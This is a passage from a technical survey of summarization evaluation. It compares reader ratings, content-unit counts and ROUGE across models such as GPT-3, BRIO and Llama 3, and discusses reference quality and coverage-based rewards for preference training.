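In a smaller test of 20 comparisons, Refresh beat BanditSum on coverage, with an average rank of 1.34 against 1.58. Both systems train on ROUGE, but BanditSum's designers wanted to show that their method optimized it more exactly. Their method reduced repetition but did not improve coverage, although 20 comparisons are too few to be conclusive.

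### GPT-3: the highest rating and the lowest count

Liu and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2022, as the preference-tuned model. On the 100 articles with reader ratings, they compared it with BART, BRIO and T0, a model trained on many language tasks. The rating in the table measures how well a summary captures the article's key points.

| Summaries | Rating (1–5) | ACU | Words |
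|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.76 | 0.268 | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.52 | 0.367 | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.49 | 0.429 | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.24 | 0.295 | 61.6 |
| Human references | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

GPT-3's summaries included about three of the 11 facts in a typical reference summary, while BRIO's included nearly five. GPT-3's summaries were as long as BART's, so length doesn't explain the low count.

The football article about Oscar and David Ospina shows the same split. BRIO's summary expresses seven of the reference's nine ACUs, including that Oscar is Brazilian and that he went off at half-time. GPT-3's summary expresses three. It doesn't name Ospina, but it reports that television pundits thought the referee should have given a penalty and that some thought the collision deserved a red card. These details don't count toward its ACU score because the reference doesn't mention them. Raters who had read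 the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33.

OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised training on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had given 7 out of 7 for overall quality, a method it called FeedME. It did not train this model against a reward model, so these results are not a case of a learned reward raising ratings at the expense of coverage. Only the next version, text-davinci-003, used PPO with reward models trained on human comparisons. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces these training descriptions in an appendix, taken from OpenAI's "Model index for researchers".

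*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, corrects its author's earlier claim that reinforcement learning explained text-davinci-002's odd behavior. According to a comment there, OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the top-rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models were trained with reinforcement learning, a learned reward could have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly.

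The difference in training matters because supervised training teaches the model to imitate a fixed set of outputs that people have already rated highest, so the model has no reward to over-optimize.

The comparison has two other gaps. BART and BRIO had trained on the CNN/Daily Mail references, while GPT-3 received only an instruction to summarize, so it had no way to learn which facts those references usually include. There are also no ACU counts for GPT-3 before OpenAI tuned it. Its count may have been even lower before tuning, in which case tuning improved coverage. A proper test would compare the original model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on the same articles with the same prompt.

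### Later models on the same articles

Zhang and colleagues' count shows that preference-trained models don't always do so badly. It includes three such models, GPT-4 and two instruction-following versions of Llama 3, each of which received one example summary in its prompt. A summary's content score is the fraction of question-answer pairs it expresses.

| System | Content score | Normalized score | ROUGE-2 F1 | Length in tokens |
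|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 103 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 83 |
| BART | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 70 |

GPT-4 covered almost as much of the reference summaries' content as BRIO did, but its ROUGE-2 score was only slightly more than half as high. Someone comparing the two by ROUGE would greatly underestimate GPT-4's coverage.

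GPT-4 used about 50% more tokens than BRIO to match it, and fell slightly behind BART after the length penalty. Llama 3 8B's average length is partly an artifact, because the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself. The sample is only 50 articles. The models also differ from GPT-3 in size, training data and how their developers used preferences, so the results don't separate the effect of preference training from general improvement.

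### Counting key facts before and after preference training

*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) makes the before-and-after comparison missing from the GPT-3 results, but with language models instead of human judges. The researchers had 13 models summarize 2,000 documents from each of seven datasets, including news, medical papers, government reports and meetings. Llama 3 models then judged the summaries. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 92,000 pairs of these summaries. In each pair, the chosen summary had scored at least 4 out of 5, and the rejected one at least a point lower.

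They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the pairs without a separate reward model. In its standard form, the loss for a chosen summary $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the summarizer in training and $\pi_0$ is its starting version. This is the reward-model loss from the Reddit experiments, with the reward replaced by how much more probable the summary has become. If training has raised the chosen summary's log-probability by 4 and lowered the rejected one's by 2, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the difference is 0.6 and the loss is −log 0.65, or 0.44.

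The researchers repeated the training with four kinds of feedback. An automatic evaluation then measured completeness (the share of key facts that a summary includes), faithfulness, and conciseness. The table gives these scores as percentages.

| Feedback used in training | Completeness | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.3 | 86.4 | 45.0 |
| One overall score, from Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 83.6 | 45.3 |
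| One overall score, from Llama 3 70B | 59.5 | 87.8 | 51.4 |
| Ratings of all three qualities, from Llama 3 70B | 58.1 | 88.9 | 51.6 |
| Checks of key facts and sentences, from Llama 3 70B | 61.4 | 93.1 | 65.9 |

Training on the stronger judge's overall score most closely resembles training on an ordinary preference reward. It raised completeness by 1.2 points and conciseness by 6.4, so the summaries improved mainly by omitting material that was less important. Completeness accounted for only about an eighth of the total gain across the three measures. Training on separate ratings did no better, even though one of the three ratings was for completeness.

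Training on the weaker judge's scores produced almost the same gain in completeness but lowered faithfulness by 2.8 points. That model's summaries would contain slightly more of the key facts but also more false statements.

Feedback based on key facts and individual sentences gave the largest gain in completeness, 3.1 points. It also raised completeness from 59.6% to 63.2% in a larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct. Because this feedback measures key facts directly, these gains are weak evidence of how rewards based on overall quality affect completeness.

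The experiment has two limits as a test of preference training. Meta had already given both starting models some preference training, so Song and colleagues measured the effect of adding more. Language models also supplied both the feedback and the final counts. With changes as small as one point, even a slight bias shared by the feedback and the counts could account for the whole improvement in coverage from training on overall scores.

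## Why readers' preferences and content-unit counts disagree

Readers rated the tuned GPT-3's news summaries highest although they had the lowest atomic content unit (ACU) scores, and rated BRIO's no higher than BART's although BRIO's had more ACUs. There is good evidence for two possible explanations. Readers may reward something other than coverage, such as length or fluent writing. The references may also be poor, so a summary can match few of their facts and still cover the article well.

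### Rating summaries without the article

Liu and colleagues tested the first explanation by having crowd workers judge the same summaries in four ways. The summaries came from RoSE's 12 CNN/Daily Mail systems and covered 100 articles. For the first three methods in the table, three workers scored each summary from 1 to 5.

| Method | What workers saw besides the summary | What they judged | Agreement (alpha) |
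|---|---|---|---|
| Without the article | Nothing | How good it seems as a summary of some longer news article | 0.35 |
| With the article | The article | Whether it has all the key points and only those | 0.22 |
| Against the reference | The reference | How similar the information is | 0.27 |
| ACU count | The reference and its ACUs | Whether each unit is present | 0.76 |

These are the Pearson correlations between the systems' average scores:

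| | Without the article | With the article | Against the reference | Normalized ACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the article | 0.93 | – | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Against the reference | −0.06 | −0.25 | – | 0.76 |
| Summary length | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

A worker who hasn't seen the article can't know what a summary leaves out. Yet the systems ranked almost identically whether or not workers saw the article, so reading it seems to have changed the scores very little.

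Workers who gave an overall impression of how well a summary matched the reference largely agreed with the ACU counts, with a correlation of 0.76 in the table. The disagreement therefore comes from whether people judge with a reference, not from whether they give an overall impression or count individual facts.

Individual workers showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples both with and without the article. On average, a worker's ratings with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' ratings with it. The workers' own tastes seem to have affected their ratings more than what they learned from the article, though four workers are too few to settle the matter.

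Workers who hadn't seen the articles also rated GPT-3's summaries highest, at 3.72, and the human references lowest, at 2.85. They couldn't have known what the references omitted, so they must have disliked something in the text itself, perhaps that it was short or had originally been a list of bullet points.

### How much length explains

The correlation of −0.09 overstates the disagreement between readers and ACU counts, because the normalized score removes credit for length while readers seem to give it. Across the 12 systems, the unnormalized ACU score has a correlation of 0.76 with length, calculated from the published averages. Systems that write longer summaries tend to cover more of the reference, so some of the readers' apparent preference for length may be a preference for coverage.

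A partial correlation estimates how two scores $x$ and $y$ would be related if a third quantity $z$, here length, were the same for every system:

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Controlling for length, the correlation between ratings with the article and normalized ACU scores is (−0.093 + 0.875 × 0.296)/0.462, or 0.36. The correlation between ratings with the article and ratings against the reference rises from −0.25 to 0.58. At equal length, then, readers seem to prefer some of the same systems that score well against references. But ratings with and without the article still have a partial correlation of 0.74. With only 12 systems, all three figures are rough, and the 0.36 could easily be due to chance.

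Comparisons among summaries of the same article matter more for training. In these comparisons, ratings made with the article had a correlation of 0.55 with length and 0.075 with the normalized ACU score. Noise in the ratings can't explain why the correlation with the ACU score is so low. If agreement between workers has an alpha of 0.22, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.46 (where 1 means no noise), and correcting for noise in both measures raises the correlation only to about 0.12. The plain ACU score would probably correlate somewhat better with the ratings, since it doesn't penalize length.

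Length also can't explain why readers preferred GPT-3's summaries to BART's, because the two were equally long on average. Either GPT-3's writing appealed to readers for other reasons, or its summaries contained important facts that the references lack.

### What is wrong with the news references

There is direct evidence that many reference summaries lack important facts. On CNN/Daily Mail, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries' overall quality from 1 to 7. The articles' first three sentences averaged 6.23, while the reference summaries averaged 5.54. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher, so the researchers read those cases to check for mistakes.

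They mostly agreed with the labelers. Thirteen of the 20 references omitted one of the article's key points. The news sites' editors often wrote highlights for someone who had already read the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten references contained information that wasn't in the article, so at least three had both faults. Labelers preferred the reference by a similar margin in only seven cases.

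The researchers chose these 20 cases because the references had done so badly, so the 13-in-20 rate of omitting a key point doesn't apply to references in general. But removing these cases would raise the references' average relative score by about 0.5 points, which is most of the 0.69-point gap.

Length also contributes to this result, since the opening sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that opening sentences cut to 314 characters would score 5.68, only 0.14 above the references. They used the trend for opening sentences, in which each extra 100 characters adds 0.34 points. For references, 100 characters add only 0.14 points, so references of 475 characters would score about 5.77, still 0.46 below the opening sentences. Length therefore explains between a third and four fifths of the gap, depending on which trend is used.

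Comparing summaries of similar length avoids this problem. The language model T5, which was trained on these references, wrote summaries that averaged 316 characters, almost the same length as the references. Labelers rated T5's summaries 5.92, higher than the references.

The added information also distorts content-unit counts. If two of a reference's 11 units describe facts that aren't in the article, a faithful summary can score at most 9/11, or 0.82, and a summarizer can do better only by guessing.

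### New references from professional writers

Two teams paid people to write better references. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models*, had three news experts summarize 200 articles from each of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. One expert led the writing and the other two checked every summary. Each summary had to include the main entities, dates, events and results, where the article gave them, without becoming a list. A CNN/Daily Mail summary took 25 to 30 minutes. The new references averaged 51 words, against 50 for the old ones.

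The researchers then scored the same model summaries against both sets. Their GPT-3 model was text-davinci-002, the version in RoSE. The table gives ROUGE-1 F1 scores.

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail, old references | New references | XSum, old references | New references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 20.0 | 31.7 |
| BART-large | 39.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 |
| PEGASUS-large | 39.1 | 36.7 | 35.2 | 21.4 |

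BART and PEGASUS had learned to write like the old references, and they lost much of their advantage when the references changed. On CNN/Daily Mail, BART's nine-point lead over GPT-3 almost disappeared, although GPT-3 still trailed on ROUGE-2, 15.2 to 18.2. On XSum, GPT-3 went from last to first by a wide margin. ROUGE scores don't separate how much of the original advantage came from choosing the same facts as the references and how much came from using the same phrases.

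People rated summaries of 50 articles from each dataset. They preferred GPT-3's summaries to the old references and to nearly all the other models' summaries, but not to the new ones written by experts.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, hired six freelancers who had written blog posts, product descriptions or similar texts. Three of them summarized each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, covering 50 articles from each dataset. Crowd workers then judged a sample of the summaries. In the table, faithfulness runs from 0 to 1 and the other ratings from 1 to 5. Instruct Davinci is a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

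| Summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The original references are therefore a poor guide to how well people can summarize, and poor examples for models to learn from. Instruct Davinci's faithfulness on XSum fell from 0.97 to 0.77 when its prompt included five of that dataset's references.

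Better references also changed how ROUGE-L scores related to faithfulness. Systems that scored higher against the original XSum references tended to be less faithful (a Kendall correlation of −0.27), but the correlation was clearly positive when the freelancers' references were used instead.

The researchers then had people compare 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by a freelancer and one by Instruct Davinci. The two sets had nearly equal average lengths. When asked which summary contained more facts, people chose the freelancer's 51.1% of the time, with an agreement of 0.32. When asked which they preferred overall, they split evenly between the freelancers and the model, with an agreement of 0.07. Agreement was low on both questions, but the question about facts left less room for personal taste.

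One of these judges had also written summaries for the study, using few phrases from the articles. The same judge preferred Instruct Davinci's summaries 57% of the time, even though they copied heavily. The reference summary a person writes can therefore differ from the kind of summary that person likes to read.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' results also suggest that readers' ratings and reference-based scores disagree mainly about systems of similar quality. On CNN/Daily Mail with the original references, ROUGE-L had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with systems' average relevance ratings. Among RoSE's 12 systems, its correlation with ratings from readers who saw the article was −0.21. The first correlation is probably higher because it includes some very weak systems, such as untuned GPT-3 models with relevance ratings below 2, which almost any metric would rank near the bottom.

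Other researchers replaced the references with a language model's summaries. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), experts compared pairs of summaries of 50 articles on salience, the paper's word for coverage. Ties counted as wins for both sides. GPT-3.5 beat a BART model trained on the original references by 44 to 10, but it beat a version of BRIO trained with GPT-4's help by only 32 to 29. A small model could come close to GPT-3.5 on rated coverage with better training material, though BRIO's ranking method also contributed. When both small models were trained with GPT-4's help and compared directly, BRIO beat BART by 41 to 22.

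*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses summaries written by language models as its references because the original references are poor. This is cheap and avoids the faults that Stiennon and colleagues found, but it makes one model's choice of facts the standard for all other models.

None of these teams extracted content units from the new references. Rescoring GPT-3's and BART's summaries against units from Wang and colleagues' references would remove the effect of shared phrases and show how much of GPT-3's low ACU score came from using the old highlights as references.

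### Human summaries against the models of early 2026

If bad references cause the disagreement, readers should favor the references when they are good. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) concluded from human evaluations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more fluent and more factual summaries than the people who wrote the references. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, June 2026) reported nearly the opposite for content.

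One study compared human reference summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi-K2.5. Stronger models have appeared since. The sources came from five datasets: Chinese web novels, research papers rewritten as news, groups of news articles about one event, recorded scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers saw the source and all six summaries in random order, without being told that one was human. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six.

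Workers ranked the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. A preference for longer summaries can't explain the lead in informativeness, because the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources.

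Agreement on informativeness was between 0.75 and 0.84, far above the 0.22 in RoSE. Some of the difference comes from selection, since only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test that required their scores to match an expert's, and the researchers later excluded workers whose scores drifted from everyone else's. Still, these workers rated the human summaries higher on content but some models' summaries higher on coherence, so careful readers don't simply give higher content scores to smoother text.

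The models might have seen the published references during training, so the researchers paid 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, 24 per dataset. Each writer had up to two hours and could not use AI tools. The human summaries' lead in informativeness grew on every dataset, for example from 0.34 to 0.43 points on science news. Increases of 0.04 to 0.09 points on 24 sources could be chance, but the lead didn't depend on the models having seen the published references or on the writers being professionals.

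Document length may matter more. When the five models judged the science news summaries, they rated those written by people 0.18 points higher for informativeness on the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 points higher on the longest third. The gap might be small or absent for ordinary news articles, which are much shorter.

*References Matter*, a 2025 study of mostly shorter texts, found roughly that. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents in 12 genres. Each document had five human summaries and one from each of four models.

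| Summaries | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.26 | 4.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.23 | 4.66 |
| People | 4.22 | 4.54 |
| Llama3-3B | 4.09 | 4.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.07 | 4.42 |

Three of the four models scored higher than people on coherence, which fits the paper's remark that the models typically scored higher. On relevance, however, people were level with the two best models and ahead of the other two.

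The 2026 conversation study by Zhou and colleagues points much more strongly in the opposite direction, since its human references, many of them very short, covered fewer key facts than any model's summaries. So we can't infer much about a reference's coverage from the fact that a person wrote it, unless we also know the writer's instructions and length limit.

Readers ranked the reference summaries last in RoSE and first in the 2026 comparison, though they could see the source both times. Better references probably explain much of the change, but the raters, the models and the kinds of text also differed. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues collected ratings but did not count content units, so their results don't show whether counting units from their references would rank the models as readers did.

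### Units drawn from the source

Counting content units from the source instead of a reference can help show whether counts and readers' preferences disagree because the references are poor or because readers reward length and style. If poor references are the problem, the summaries readers prefer should contain more source units, and counts of those units should agree with ratings better than counts of reference units do. If readers reward length and style, changing the units should make little difference, and ratings should still vary with length and style among summaries that contain the same number of important facts.

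Wang and colleagues tested the reference summaries themselves by having three annotators list the important entities, dates, events and results in each article, and then those in its summary. The table gives the share of the article's important items that the summary includes.

| Items | CNN/Daily Mail, old references | New references | XSum, old references | New references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
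| Entities | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Dates | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Events | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Results | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The old CNN/Daily Mail references contained only about half of the important events and fewer than half of the results, although they were about as long as the new ones. This strongly supports the second explanation. The size of the gap is less certain, because the experts were told to include exactly these four kinds of information. The annotators also judged each article together with its summary, which may have influenced what they considered important.

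RoSE has some evidence on whether units taken from the source agree better with ratings. SummaQA, the question-answering score that Scialom and colleagues used, takes its questions from the article, while Lite3Pyramid takes its units from the reference. The table gives their system-level Kendall correlations with the human judgments.

| Metric | Ratings without the article | Ratings with the article | Normalized ACU |
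|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| SummaQA | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Lite3Pyramid | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The comparison of ROUGE-1, SummaQA and Lite3Pyramid fits the first explanation at least as well as the second. SummaQA, which is based on the article, matches readers' preferences better than ROUGE-1 does, which fits the second explanation. But Lite3Pyramid matches them better still, and its units come from the supposedly bad references. SummaQA also matches the preferences of people who hadn't read the article better than those of people who had. The most likely reason is that neither SummaQA nor Lite3Pyramid penalizes length. A longer summary can answer more questions and imply more units, and these readers preferred longer summaries.

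Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, built a source-based metric that does penalize length. Its units are n-grams, not facts. Each n-gram $t$ in a document $d$ gets an importance score $w_t$, which is high if $t$ is frequent in this document but rare in others, and a rank $r_t$, where 1 is the most important. The score of a summary $s$ is

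$$m(s, d) = \alpha_{s,d}\, \frac{\sum_{t \in s} W_t}{\sum_{t \in d} W_t}, \qquad W_t = \tanh\!\left(\frac{w_t}{r_t}\right),$$

where $W_t$ is 0 for n-grams that aren't in the document, and $\alpha_{s,d}$ reduces the score of summaries that are long relative to the document. If the top n-gram has an importance score of 2, its weight is tanh(2), or 0.96. If the tenth has a score of 1, its weight is tanh(0.1), or 0.10. A few distinctive names and phrases therefore determine most of the score.

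The table gives system-level Spearman correlations with people's ratings of relevance on news articles, scientific papers and government reports.

| Metric | News (SummEval) | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Weighted source n-grams | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| The two combined | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The source-based metric was better on CNN/Daily Mail articles, where we know the references are weak, and worse on the two kinds of long document. This is roughly what the second explanation predicts if the long documents have better references, though Gigant and colleagues didn't measure those references' quality. The length penalty improved the metric's agreement with people, so a preference for longer summaries can't explain why it did well. As the researchers replaced more references with three random sentences from the source, ROUGE-1's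 correlation fell, while their metric's stayed the same because it doesn't use references.

If it were used as a reward, this metric would share ROUGE's weaknesses. Gigant and colleagues acknowledge that a program could score well just by selecting text with the most heavily weighted n-grams.

A decisive test would count facts instead of words and hold length constant. RoSE already has most of the data for this, since GPT-3's and BART's summaries of the same 100 articles have the same average length and readers have rated both. Someone would still have to list the key facts in each article, without seeing the reference or the summaries, and count how many each summary contains. If GPT-3's summaries contained more of these facts than BART's, its low ACU score would be largely due to the references. If they contained fewer, it would mean that readers preferred summaries that left out more of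 the key facts.

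## Using coverage itself as the reward

Researchers who want better coverage can reward it directly. But coverage is a form of recall, so it is a poor reward on its own. Suppose a 400-word article contains ten key facts and a summarizer has four possible outputs. The last three columns show coverage minus a length penalty, $R = \text{coverage} - \lambda \cdot \text{words}/400$.

| Output | Words | Key facts | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 3$ |
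|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Short summary | 50 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Long summary | 90 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| The whole article | 400 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −2.00 |

Without a length penalty, copying the whole article maximizes the reward, because the copy expresses every unit. With the penalty, one more fact still adds 0.1 to coverage, but including it raises the reward only if it takes fewer than $40/\lambda$ words. That limit is 80 words when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and about 13 words when $\lambda$ is 3. The long summary uses 20 words for each fact that the short one lacks, so it gets a higher reward than the short one when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a lower reward when $\lambda$ is 3.

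A conciseness term has a similar effect. FineSurE measures conciseness as the share of sentences that support a key fact. Suppose this share is 8/20 for the article, 3/4 for the long summary and 1 for the two shorter outputs. The average of coverage and conciseness is then 0.70 for the article, 0.78 for the long summary, 0.80 for the short one and 0.65 for the single line.

### Giving important words more weight

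An early design kept ROUGE but changed how much each word counts. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, trained a small network to predict which words in a sentence are salient, their term for important. They had no labels for importance, so they used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles in which people had marked the answers. A word gets a high weight $\eta(w)$ if it looks like part of an answer. Their reward, ROUGESal, is ROUGE-L with these weights. If $M$ contains the matched words,

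$$P = \frac{\sum_{w \in M} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in \text{cand}} \eta(w)}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{w \in M} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in \text{ref}} \eta(w)}.$$

Answers are often names and numbers, so a wrong verb lowers the reward only slightly. For the reference "the company fired the chief executive" and the summary "the company praised the chief executive", plain ROUGE-L is 5/6, or 0.83. If "company", "chief" and "executive" each have a weight of 0.3, each verb 0.1 and "the" 0.02, ROUGESal gives the false summary 0.94/1.04, or 0.90.

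Pasunuru and Bansal started from a supervised summarizer like See and colleagues' and trained it on 5,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles with a mixed loss.

| Measure | Supervised | ROUGE-L reward | ROUGESal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 39.41 | 39.99 | 40.36 |
| ROUGESal | 42.14 | 43.05 | 46.56 |
| Reference keywords included (%) | 28.00 | 28.80 | 30.86 |
| Reading-test answers included (%) | 59.36 | 60.67 | 64.66 |

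Neither the ROUGESal score nor the keyword measure is an independent check, because the score is the reward and the network behind the reward also picked the keywords. The reading-test answers are better evidence, because they are the names that CNN/Daily Mail's original reading test blanked out. The share of these names included in the summaries was four points higher for the ROUGESal model than for the ROUGE model. But this measure has no length penalty, and a summary can include a name without the fact about it. The ROUGESal model also wrote fewer new phrases than the ROUGE model, which the researchers think is because it copied more names.

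They also tried an entailment reward, the average probability that the reference implies each sentence of the summary. Very short sentences scored too well, so they multiplied the reward by the summary's length divided by the reference's. The published formula doesn't cap this factor, so padding a summary with statements the reference clearly implies would raise its reward. They report no summary lengths that would show whether this happened.

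Crowd workers compared two summaries of each of 100 articles, one from a model trained on both rewards and one from See and colleagues' model. On relevance, they preferred the new model's summary for 55 articles and the other for 34, with 11 ties. A gap this wide would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But the workers didn't see summaries from the ROUGE-trained model, so the result doesn't show that weighting the words helped.

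### Rewarding answers to questions

Scialom and colleagues tried a question-answering reward alongside the ROUGE reward that ruined their model's readability. As before, a question-answering model reads only the summary and fills in names blanked out of the article. Let $Q_F$ be the average word overlap between its answers and the right ones, and $Q_C$ the average probability it assigns to the right answers. The reward is

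$$r = 0.86\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27\,Q_C + 0.64\,Q_F.$$

Raising $Q_C$ by 5 points therefore increases the reward as much as raising ROUGE-L by 13 points. The researchers chose the weights to predict the readability and relevance ratings given to Paulus and colleagues' summaries, so the reward isn't purely a measure of coverage. $Q_C$ correlated about equally with readability (0.33) and relevance (0.31).

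The question-based models were trained on CNN/Daily Mail. Because the questions come from the article, the models could also be trained on texts without reference summaries, using only the question-answering part of the reward. In three versions, such texts made up half of the training data. The table adds the question-based models to the earlier human ratings of summaries of 50 articles.

| Reward | Extra texts without references | Readability | Relevance |
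|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | – | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | – | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Questions and ROUGE-L, equal weights | – | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Questions and ROUGE-L, fitted weights | – | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Same | Reddit posts | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| Same | CNN/Daily Mail validation articles | 6.40 | 6.75 |
| Same | CNN/Daily Mail test articles | 6.89 | 6.80 |

All five question-based models scored higher on relevance than the supervised model, by 0.39 to 0.98 points. The raters were independent of the reward, and none of the 50 articles was used to fit the reward's weights. The best model was trained on the test articles, though without their reference summaries. This probably doesn't explain its score, since the model trained on validation articles scored almost the same.

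The comparison with the ROUGE reward is less fair. The supervised loss had a weight of 0.5 in the mixture for the question-based models, but 0.0016 for the ROUGE model, a setting taken from Paulus and colleagues. The extra supervision may explain much of the difference in readability.

Two of these models also received nearly the same reward, although people rated their readability a full point apart. Under the fitted weights, the equal-weights model scored 136.43 and the fitted-weights model scored 136.40.

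### Feedback on key facts

Once language models could match key facts to summaries, researchers could use content units themselves as the training signal. The Llama 3 experiments by Song and colleagues are the most thorough test of this so far.

For the detailed checks, Llama 3 70B extracted up to 16 key facts from the document's reference summary and decided which ones a summary expressed. It also checked each sentence for errors. The score is

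$$\text{Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\text{faithfulness} + \text{completeness} + \text{conciseness}\big),$$

where faithfulness is the share of sentences without errors.

One training pair summarizes a radio report about the Pakistani president's visit to Washington. The chosen summary, by GPT-4 Turbo, scored 100% for faithfulness, 60% for completeness and 100% for conciseness, an average of 87%. The rejected one, by Mistral 7B, scored 25%, 60% and 50%, an average of 45%. Both covered three of the five key facts, so the preference for the first summary came entirely from its higher faithfulness and conciseness scores.

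The same example contains two errors that affect the completeness score. The judge credited GPT-4 Turbo's summary with saying that the president was visiting Washington, but the summary mentions only "concerns in Washington" and his dealings with President Obama. Another key fact, that officials called the visit private, isn't in the printed transcript, so a faithful summary can't earn credit for it.

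Still, the detailed scores agreed best with human scores and produced more useful pairs. For each kind of feedback, the table shows the summary-level Spearman correlation with human scores and the share of rejected summaries that came from three older models, including BART and PEGASUS.

| Feedback | Correlation with people | Rejected summaries by older models |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, Llama 3 8B | 0.36 | 61% |
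| One overall score, Llama 3 70B | 0.47 | 74% |
| Ratings of three qualities, Llama 3 70B | 0.59 | 81% |
| Checks of key facts and sentences, Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 31% |

With the first three kinds of feedback, most pairs trained the summarizer to write less like an older model, which Llama 3 could already do. With the detailed checks, the rejected example was more often a weak summary by a modern model.

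### Did people confirm the gain?

Completeness rose from 58.3% to 61.4% in the automatic evaluation, but that evaluation is almost the same as the reward. It applies the same judge model, prompts and method of extracting key facts to new documents. The researchers therefore ran two further checks.

In one test, GPT-4o replaced Llama 3 as the judge, with the same prompts and key facts. Completeness rose by 4.1 points, slightly more than with Llama 3. The gain in faithfulness shrank from 6.7 points to 3.7.

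In the other check, crowd workers judged summaries of 70 documents, ten from each dataset, with three workers on each task. They used key facts that people had already verified for another dataset, UniSumEval. This evaluation defines the three scores as the reward does, but uses different key facts and different judges.

| Summarizer | Completeness | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
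| Llama 3 8B before training | 63.6 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| Trained on overall scores from Llama 3 8B | 66.9 | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Trained on overall scores from Llama 3 70B | 67.5 | 94.7 | 84.0 |
| Trained on ratings of three qualities | 66.4 | 92.5 | 86.9 |
| Trained on checks of key facts and sentences | 69.7 | 98.0 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 70B without this training | 65.9 | 95.3 | 79.2 |

The model trained on detailed checks gained 6.1 points of completeness and beat a model almost ten times its size on all three scores. The researchers give no margins of error. If the difference between two systems has a standard deviation of 20 points across documents, the average difference over 70 documents has a standard error of 2.4 points. The 6.1-point gain would then probably be real, but the 2.2-point lead over the model trained on the large judge's overall scores could easily be due to chance. The human counts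 therefore don't clearly show that rewarding key facts improves coverage more than rewarding general quality does.

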